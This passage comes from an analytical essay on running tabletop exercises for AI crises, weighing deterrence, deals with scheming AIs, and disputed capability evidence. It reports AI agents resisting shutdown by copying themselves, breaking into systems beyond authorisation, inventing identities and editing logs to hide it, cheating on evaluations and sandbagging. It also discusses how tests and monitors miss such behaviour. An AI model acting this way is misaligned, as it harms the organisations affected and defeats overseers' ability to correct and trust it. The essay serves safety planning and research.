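In the two-site example, a defender who knew nothing about the opponent's goals could still limit the expected loss by planning for the worst attack. Schelling called this a tradition of military planning "to attend to an enemy's capabilities, not his intentions", in a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints. But deterrence, he wrote, is about intentions, because its purpose is to influence them. Players spend much of a nuclear exercise trying to influence intentions with threats, signals and offers to stop. If an AI exercise keeps that part of the template, its players will practise threats on an opponent that may not care about losing anything.

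### What a threat assumes

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force from coercion. Brute force needs only enough strength, so it "will work against weeds or floods as well as against armies". Coercion threatens harm in order to change someone's decision, and deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent an action. His account of what coercion requires comes down to four premises:

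1. The opponent values something that a threat can reach.
2. The side making the threat knows what that is.
3. The opponent understands which behaviour will bring the punishment, and believes it can avoid the punishment by complying.
4. The two sides' interests are not completely opposed, so both prefer some compromise to hurting each other.

*Strategy and Resource Allocation*, an essay on military analysis, calls deterrence "meaningless in a zero-sum context", where whatever one side gains the other loses.

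Suppose the opponent would gain *G* by acting and would lose *L* if the other side punished it. It expects punishment with probability *q* if it acts and *r* if it holds back. Acting is then worth *G* − *qL* and holding back is worth −*rL*, so the threat works only if

*G* < (*q* − *r*)*L*

Soviet leaders had so much to lose that a small difference between *q* and *r* could outweigh anything they might gain in West Germany. If *L* is zero, no threat works. Threats also fail when *q* and *r* are equal, however painful the punishment, because the opponent gains nothing by complying. Schelling says of a victim facing certain death that the prospect "gives him no choice".

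Schelling also gives the example of a driver who threatens a collision by pushing into an intersection. He hopes that the other driver sees him and values his own car or limbs enough to stop. Schelling notes that the threat won't work against an unmanned vehicle.

### A system that can copy itself

Shutdown is the obvious threat to make against an AI system. A system with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence, but it has little reason to avoid losing one copy if another can finish the task. Suppose there are 20 copies and defenders have a 0.9 chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Real searches would not be independent, since a method that detects one copy may detect all of them, or none.

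*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* contains one player's report of a game about a rogue AI. The players shut the AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then copies were hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players mostly agreed that they had lost. Because they were judging a fictional situation, their verdict shows little beyond what informed people found plausible.

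*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that deterrence might not make sense against such a system. Once the system can replicate and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. However, the paper describes the system as "self-preserving", which means it has something to lose, and the defenders' problem is reaching it. If the system were indifferent to its own survival, defenders would have nothing to threaten even if they could reach every copy.

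The law might give AI systems something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, through which an AI could hold assets that courts could confiscate. To the worry that this would hand resources to a system waiting to turn on people, the paper answers that such a system would otherwise gather resources in less visible ways. Confiscation could plausibly restrain an AI that earns its income by trade. For an AI with a real chance of taking control of everything, *G* is so large that losing its assets would hardly matter.

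Defenders also need a threat that suits the opponent's motivations. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) calls the aggressor's motivations the first and in some ways decisive variable, and says weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter. Players facing an AI may not know how strong its motivation is or what it wants. If they threaten to delete a system that only wants to finish a task, it may work faster.

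Getting a message to an AI could be easier than getting one to Moscow, because a system with internet access can read whatever governments publish. The Los Alamos paper regards this as a weakness. Developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it, which the paper compares to giving an adversary the war plans. But an AI that reads a threat may not believe it. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a country must intend to fight and communicate that intention persuasively. If the AI never replies, players can't tell whether it believes them. In Proud Prophet, each side at least knew from the hotline that the other did not believe it.

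A threat may also change what the system reveals more than how it behaves. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of recent AI incidents, cites experiments in which penalising a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. The promise that goes with a threat may also be weak, because companies regularly replace their models. A system that expects to be retired within months whatever it does has little reason to comply, and in the formula *r* is then close to *q*.

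The necessary common interest may be easier to find with an AI system than it was with the Soviet Union. If an agent's only goal is a test score, for example, its operators could simply give it the score. But a goal that requires all the computing power on Earth leaves little to share.

Punishment can also work on a population of AI systems even if none of them understands it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models monitors that look for misaligned variants, meaning systems whose goals differ from those people intended, and take away some of their resources. These variants spread only if the expected penalty is smaller than what the other systems lose by caring about people. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the misaligned variants take over past a tipping point, because too few honest monitors remain. This kind of monitoring is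 more like controlling an infection than deterring a rival, so an exercise could borrow its rules from the pandemic template.

An AI exercise with American and Chinese teams can still use the nuclear template for what those teams do to each other, because they represent states with projects they value and diplomats who can talk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which major powers hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage them.

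### Soviet aims were disputed too

Americans argued about what the Soviet Union wanted throughout the Cold War. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategy. The panel accused the agency's analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks like one's own side. Later critics found that Team B had exaggerated the threat. Nuclear exercises were also prone to misjudging the opponent, because Americans played Red, the Soviet side. So it's fair to object that these exercises always relied on a guess about the opponent, and that an AI exercise would do the same.

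Specialists in deterrence have made a similar complaint about their own field. *Understanding Deterrence* calls the model of a rational opponent "convenient and comforting" because it requires so little knowledge of how a particular opponent decides. NIPP (2025), a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, recommends that governments tailor deterrence to each opponent's ideology, culture, goals and view of risk. According to Balzer (2024), James Schlesinger, secretary of defense in the 1970s, similarly wanted nuclear plans to fit the adversary's strategic thinking.

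The argument over Soviet aims had limits, though, because hardly anyone doubted that Soviet leaders wanted to survive, stay in power and keep a country to govern. American officials also had ways to discover their mistakes. Country experts had read Soviet military writing for decades, and diplomats had met the same counterparts year after year. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported in the early 1980s that Moscow's fear of a Western first strike, which many in the West had taken for propaganda, was real.

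An AI system has no former colleagues who can describe how it makes decisions. An expert on one model may have less than a year before a new model replaces it, possibly with different goals. War on the Rocks' tribute to Schelling, *When the world's at stake*, recalls his view that the players, rather than the theorist, supplied the knowledge and values that drove a game. A Soviet specialist could supply these for Red, but someone asked to play an AI can supply a human's values or those of an AI in a film.

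Developers can gather evidence that no student of the Kremlin could, by putting the same model in the same situation many times and changing one detail. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how the developer Anthropic did this after its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. When Anthropic repeated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs and newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was significantly less likely to attack when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised.

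Such experiments reveal behaviour more reliably than motives. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let the models continue. Anthropic had the models, the full transcripts and weeks to study them, and still changed its explanation. Players in a crisis would have only hours, and perhaps no copy of the system causing it.

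### Paying instead of threatening

If threats are unreliable, players might offer the AI something. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, propose paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. They use "schemer" to mean an AI that conspires against the people running it. Their example begins in March 2028, when a model has automated software engineering and the safety team can't tell whether it is scheming. The model never attempts a takeover, but deploying its more capable successor that December eventually leads to one. The team might have held the successor back if the earlier model had confessed.

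Timing matters because, as Shlegeris explains in a summary of *Making deals with early schemers*, an AI strong enough to take over probably won't want a deal. A weaker one might have no better option. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* comes about as close as anyone has to describing a defector from the AI's side. It suggests asking a retired schemer to review its past work and point out where copies of it secretly sabotaged safety research, in return for resources to spend later.

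The taxonomy treats the obstacles to a deal as roughly multiplicative. A deal needs gains for the AI, gains for people and promises that both sides believe, so if each has an even chance, the deal has one chance in eight. Promises to the AI are particularly difficult. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have so much control over an AI's situation that it can't easily check what they tell it. One proposal is to have an independent foundation hold the payment, so that the AI doesn't have to trust the company.

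Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that deals would be much easier with AIs that prefer a small certain gain to a large gamble. Suppose a successful takeover would give a system a million units of some resource and a failed one would give it nothing. A risk-neutral system values every unit equally. For a risk-averse one, let the value of resources grow only with their square root. The smallest certain payment that each should accept is then:

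| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Risk-neutral system | Risk-averse system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 100 |

A weak, risk-averse system would accept a small payment, and people could build a record of keeping such small promises. But nobody knows the system's attitude to risk either. Forethought proposes trying to make AIs risk-averse, which would have to happen long before the crisis that an exercise portrays.

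It is also unclear whom to pay in a deal with an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal with one chat session would bind any other copy of the same model, and reports doubts that models want anything at all. Some researchers reply that it doesn't matter whether models want anything, as long as payment changes their behaviour. They are probably right for an exercise, because the organisers need to decide how the AI responds to an offer but not whether it feels any desire.

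### Drawing the goals by lot

The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*, runs exercises without deciding the AI's goals in advance. The person who plays the AI draws its goals at random from a range that includes aligned goals (those people intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the forecast, which describes AI systems improving themselves until they surpass people by the end of 2027.

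Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one exercise and described the experience in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. A dozen people took part, in roles that included the US president, the president's chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler rolled dice at the start to set the AI's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it had to choose its own preservation whenever this conflicted with what was right for humanity.

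With those values, his AI could in principle be deterred, because it had something to lose. A different roll might have produced an AI that ignored every threat to shut it down. The other players would have had to choose their moves without knowing which kind of AI they faced.

Another participant has described two games with opposite outcomes. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, but it could not persuade even its economic partners to back its proposal, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought the United States had more leverage because of its greater computing power and influence, and that this explained the difference. Two games can't confirm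 that, because the AI's goals and the players' choices could also vary between games.

In the game that the AIs won, the AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose the lot gives equal chances to an aligned AI, a power-seeking AI with scruples and a flagrantly misaligned one, and that the test catches them with probability 0, 0.05 and 0.6. After a clean result the chances are:

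| Type of AI | Before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 33 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Power-seeking with scruples | 33 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Flagrantly misaligned | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |

The clean result is evidence against flagrant misalignment, but it raises the probability of the scrupulous power-seeker. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a related problem as a game between a designer, an aligned AI and a misaligned one. In that game, the misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so the designer learns nothing from the frequencies.

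Players have also misread an aligned AI. In one game, according to a participant's anecdote, the AI kept announcing that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other players were horrified and thought it was misaligned, but its player said afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the AIs were all misaligned, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. People tell such stories because they are surprising, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often an AI's behaviour misleads players. They do show that a person who takes a randomly drawn goal seriously can find moves the designers might not have scripted.

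Drawing the AI's goal by lot stops the organisers from making every AI a villain, and it makes the players look for actions that would work against several kinds of AI. But the organisers still write the list of goals and decide how likely each one is. Their probabilities are no better founded than the experts' 0.7 in the two-site example, and a goal missing from the list can never come up. People who play often enough to learn the odds may start to treat them as knowledge about real AI systems.

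The method also assumes that an AI has goals a person can understand and act out for an afternoon. Some games complicate this. In the one with the worried Chinese government, the AI's goals included following OpenAI's published rules for its models, so it mattered who was writing its instructions during a power struggle inside an American company. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. A reader of the account thought that in reality this would give thousands or millions of AIs separate goals. Someone familiar with the game replied that the five largest groups of AIs held about 90 per cent of the computing power and other resources, so tracking a handful was a fair approximation. That seems reasonable for a game about who will control the world, but less so for one in which a single badly instructed agent can cause the crisis.

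### Whether "adversary" is the right word

Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, object to describing AI systems as criminals. They examined 18 incidents from 2026 and prefer the word "deviant", meaning that a system departed from a rule held by a particular audience, such as its developer or a third party. Their explanation draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal find other means when they lack legitimate ones. An AI agent that can't complete its task by permitted means is in a structurally similar position. They are writing about criminal vocabulary, but their argument also counts against "rogue" and "adversary", which suggest that the system has turned against someone.

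Several of the incidents fit this description. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute said the agent did this "to complete the task it had been set". The evaluator METR found that agents that joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most often did so out of curiosity about how a test was scored.

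The institute had given some agents faulty instructions, but others behaved the same way with correct ones, so a badly specified task does not explain everything. When the maintainer challenged the agent that had used false identities, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone trying to stop it at that moment would have faced an adaptive adversary, whether or not it was hostile. But players who hear "adversary" may assume hostility and use threats or force when someone in the room could have withdrawn the task.

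If Lemieux and Abouzeid are right, the organisers should give Red a task and a scoring rule instead of a set of ambitions. Red would work around obstacles until the task was finished or cancelled, then stop. Blue would first need to find out what the operators had told the system to do. Some of the most useful moves would take little effort, such as stating which systems are off limits, or giving the agent an approved way to report that it can't finish. The people able to make those moves would need seats at the table, including the developer, the company running the test and the managers of the software platforms involved. A president and a defence secretary might have little to do until the damage spread.

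Those moves could fail badly if the view is wrong. Cancelling a task could warn a system with ambitions of its own as much as the first rung of an escalation ladder would. The incidents can't rule out such ambitions in future systems, because they come from 2026 models and include only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed. An exercise can leave the matter open by adding "a badly specified task and nothing more" to the goals from which the opponent's is drawn by lot. Blue would then have to decide whether to cancel the task without knowing whether that would end the crisis or alert the opponent.

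## Disputed evidence about what the system can do

Preparing for the worst attack, as in the two-site example, requires knowing what the AI system can do. Suppose Blue orders a cloud company to shut down a data centre. The person playing the AI replies that the system stole a password an hour ago and has already copied itself to another company's machines. The white cell must decide whether the copying worked. If it did, Blue has wasted a move and will spend the afternoon looking for copies; otherwise, the shutdown may end the crisis that morning.

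Schelling's umpires could answer this sort of question about an air base because they knew roughly how chemical weapons would affect it. An adjudicator who looks up what current AI systems can do will find careful test results that support either ruling.

### Missiles, infections and test scores

A missile launcher is a physical object with a location, so two analysts with the same good photograph should count the same number of launchers. Counting them does not change how many there are. The owner can hide some or build dummies, but there is still a correct count of the real ones.

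Specialists cannot count a pathogen's infectiousness, but they can estimate it from the cases in an outbreak. Early estimates are often poor, and the infectiousness of smallpox remained open to dispute despite long records. But each further week of an outbreak adds data, and observing a virus does not make it spread more slowly.

An evaluator measures an AI model by giving it a task with particular tools, instructions and limits on time and money, then scoring the result by some rule. Changing any of these can change the score. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

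### The missile gap and Team B

Nuclear planners argued about capabilities too, sometimes for years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles it would have. Estimates in the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest figures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by boasting about his rocket factories, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

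American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. An exercise organiser who gave Red several hundred missiles in 1959 would have had respectable sources for a number that was at least ten times too high.

Team B's dispute with the Central Intelligence Agency also concerned weapons. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. Waiting and counting the bombers was enough to settle that disagreement. The panel also noted that there was no evidence of a working Soviet system for finding submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one unnoticed, a possibility that photographs could not rule out.

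Organisers of nuclear exercises also relied on figures that depended on how someone had run a test, including estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. American analysts inferred accuracy partly from the radio signals that missiles sent during test flights, and Soviet engineers encrypted some of those signals. The test flights crossed Soviet territory, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic. In the 1980s the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, an important Soviet missile, years after the higher estimate had become part of the case that American silos were vulnerable.

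### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish

The time horizon is a common measure of AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

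METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If the runs count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead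 of its rivals.

The usual rule of counting exploits as failures makes sense for a test, but an AI system in a crisis does not have to follow a test's rules. When the adjudicator is deciding whether the system can break into a hospital's network, there is a good case for counting exploits as successes, because the move consists of finding a flaw and using it. Runs in which the model stole an answer file are poor evidence that it could work out how a damaged electricity grid will behave, because that problem has no answer file to steal. The adjudicator may therefore need different horizons for different moves in the same game.

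METR's estimates would be uncertain even if no model cheated. The best models now succeed at most of the tasks in the older collection, and METR (2026) warned in March that this makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one modelling mistake had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Correcting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans might lower the leading models' horizons by about another 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent.

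ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, but an adjudicator ruling on one system's move needs to know that system's horizon. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

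In November METR published results that included much longer tasks. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to an account by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

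Results outside METR are just as uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than such results show. Exercise organisers who give their fictional AI a single level of ability risk making it too good at office work or too bad at hacking.

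### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best Standard result at maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

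Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its own company designed for it. People who see only the headline figure can easily confuse the two. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase was to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by changing two settings, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

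Which of these scores organisers should use depends partly on where the fictional system is running. On its developer's servers, it has the developer's memory features. A copy on stolen machines might lack them until it built a substitute. It might do so fairly quickly, because when ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own search programs and planners for each game.

### Systems that recognise a test

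In one of the AI Futures games, safety tests misleadingly showed no problems with an AI's goals. Tests of ability can mislead in a similar way if a model has what researchers call evaluation awareness, meaning it detects that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Scores fell by up to 0.08 when every model was asked the same fixed set of questions instead of the questions that worked best for it. Nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

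A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed their compliance by more than 1 per cent when they thought they were observed. Another study it cites found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. There is also evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, which is mildly reassuring for assessments of what a system can do. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

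Sandbagging would mislead an adjudicator more directly, because the score would understate what the system can do. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether experts could detect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests than they could. It also gave models harmless odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

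The testers classified one model out of five correctly. They missed a sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

However, training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This matters less to an adjudicator, who needs to know how capable the system is rather than whether it was honest. The method requires access to the model's internal settings. A developer has that access, but a government watching an attack from outside may not.

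The result is also narrow, because the study used ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of testers, and the sandbagging models had been built to underperform. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system that chose on its own to hide an ability might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about hiding it, or harder, because it might resist the training.

Once people suspect sandbagging, they can read a low score as a sign of high ability. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra reported slightly lower scores than GPT-6 Astra's on its high-level biology tests, along with more signs that the model knew it was being tested. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology, while another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the model probably recognized the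 tests and was in effect sandbagging. He may be right, but different tests of the same model often disagree for more ordinary reasons. His argument resembles Team B's about submarine detection, which treated a lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion.

Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and that a model with the skill would hide it half the time. A low score then lowers the chance that the model has the skill from one in two to one in three. This is weaker evidence than a low score from an honest model would be. A low score could raise the probability only if incapable models were less likely than capable ones to score badly.

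### What the Cold War disputes leave out

These disputes differ from those over Soviet weapons mostly in degree. Missile accuracy also depended on test conditions, owners concealed data, and experts' estimates suited their employers. One difference does seem to be of kind, because it is possible that nobody knows what an AI system can do, including the company that built it. The Americans were trying to find out how many missiles Khrushchev had, and he knew the rough number.

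METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which considers how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, comes close to this situation. METR saw confidential evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Removing the redactions would have told readers more, but it would not have settled the question.

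Delay makes the problem worse because a developer can build a stronger model before anyone settles what the current one can do. The missile gap dispute took four years to resolve, but Soviet missiles changed little in that time. In June 2026 METR could not reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and by September OpenAI had a much stronger model.

### A plan in three steps

The disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol could decide the outcome of a game. Suppose Red proposes a plan with three steps in a row, each of which would take a skilled person 40 hours. METR's S-shaped curve gives the chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t*. If the slope is 0.6 for each doubling of task length, that chance is

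P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, P is 0.5. Halving the task raises it to about 0.65. The slope is an assumption for this example and not METR's estimate for the model. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of success is P³:

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Horizon | One 40-hour step | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 0.25 | 0.02 |
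| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| As success | 270 hours | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The horizons in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 24, and the plan's chances differ by a factor of 37. A steeper slope would widen the gap between the chances. With a slope of 1, they would range from 0.003 to 0.83.

The table also omits the uncertainty within each row. The estimate that discards the cheating runs has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That corresponds to a chance of success between 0.02 and 0.98 for the whole plan, so an adjudicator could defend almost any ruling with that row alone.

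The probabilities also depend on the assumption that the three steps succeed or fail independently. If a model that manages one step is certain to manage the other two, the plan is as likely to succeed as a single step, so the top row's 0.02 becomes 0.25. If a system with the shortest horizon could make 56 independent attempts at the whole plan, it would succeed at least once with a probability of about 0.59, the same as a single attempt by the system with the longest horizon. The number of copies, and whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders, may therefore matter as much as the disputed test.

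Results from real work suggest much lower odds. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 per cent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If typical tasks in the two groups took 3 and 6 hours, both figures fit the same curve with a horizon of just under three hours. A 40-hour step would then succeed about 9 per cent of the time, and the three-step plan would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

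Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. His argument is reasonable for ordinary research, where tasks are messier than those a computer can mark. But OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code to run models. The institute's network test suggests that an average over office tasks would be a poor guide to how well AI can break into a network.

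### Playing without an agreed answer

The simplest way to run the exercise is to write one capability sheet, listing what the system can do and the chance that each kind of move succeeds. Adjudicators can then rule quickly and consistently, and players don't have to debate benchmarks. This works well for an exercise about hospital generators or sharing scarce supplies, where a different estimate of the AI's ability would change little. It works less well for a rehearsal of containment, because the organisers choose the lesson when they write the sheet. If they give the AI's plan a 0.02 chance of success, players will probably learn that watching and waiting works, but if they give it 0.59, players will learn to shut things down early.

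Always assuming the worst does not spare exercise designers from deciding how capable the AI should be. In the two-site example, the damage from the worst attack was known. But if designers used the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly every move the AI made would succeed, and players would have very little to practise.

Another approach is to repeat the game with different sheets and see which decisions change. This works best if the organisers first work out where a decision ought to change. Suppose a network shutdown does 10 units of harm, a successful plan would do 100, and the shutdown is certain to stop the plan. The shutdown is then justified if the plan's chance of success is above 0.1. Chances of 0.24 and 0.59 both justify it, while a chance of 0.02 does not. Two sheets, one on each side of 0.1, would therefore be more useful than five that all lead to the same choice.

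Repeated play needs many players, however, and cabinet ministers rarely have time for a second game. Chance also obscures the comparison. If the adjudicator rolls dice against a probability of 0.02 in one game and 0.59 in another, the two games will end the same way about 41 per cent of the time. Organisers can avoid some of this randomness by recording Blue's decision and calculating how it would have fared under every sheet, without relying on the dice. That only works up to the first result that Blue learns about, because its later decisions depend on what it has seen. The simplified games that Rautenbach recommends, played dozens of times by people with more time, are a better way to compare policies.

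An exercise for senior officials would be more realistic if the organisers hid the system's true capabilities and handed out rival expert briefings. An evaluator might report an 11-hour horizon and explain its rule on cheating, the developer might describe how staff use the model, and an outside specialist might suspect sandbagging. The organisers would secretly choose one capability sheet before play and base all their rulings on it. Blue could order another test, but it would take hours of fictional time, and the briefers might disagree about the result too. Players would have to ask what each expert had measured and which of their own responses they could reverse if that expert was wrong.

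This format takes more work, because each briefing needs an author who can defend it under questioning. It also tempts players to judge their decisions by an outcome that depended on luck. If the organisers reveal at the end that the horizon was 270 hours, players who believed the most alarming expert will feel wise, even if their decisions would have been reckless under a different draw. Organisers can guard against this in the debrief by showing how the same decisions would have turned out under the other sheets before revealing which one they used.

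## No agreed sign that a crisis has begun

Dark Winter's players knew they faced a crisis because the president announced it, based on one laboratory result. An AI exercise can open the same way, with a briefer announcing that a model has escaped. In reality, someone would first have to decide whether an odd log entry was the start of a crisis or an ordinary bug. Health officials and missile-warning officers have a signature of onset, an observation that the responsible bodies have agreed in advance to treat as the start of a crisis. Governments and companies have not agreed on one for AI.

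### How the older fields recognise a start

Health officials begin with a case definition, a list of symptoms and test results that doctors use to decide which patients to count. The American definition of smallpox is a sudden high fever followed by a rash of firm, deep blisters, all at the same stage, with no other apparent cause. A laboratory can confirm the case by finding the virus or its DNA. The Centers for Disease Control advises against testing patients who don't fit the description, because smallpox is gone from nature and almost any positive result from such a patient would be wrong.

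Case definitions can change during an outbreak. In February 2020, China's Hubei province began counting Covid patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test, and it reported nearly 15,000 new cases in a day, most of them due to the new definition.

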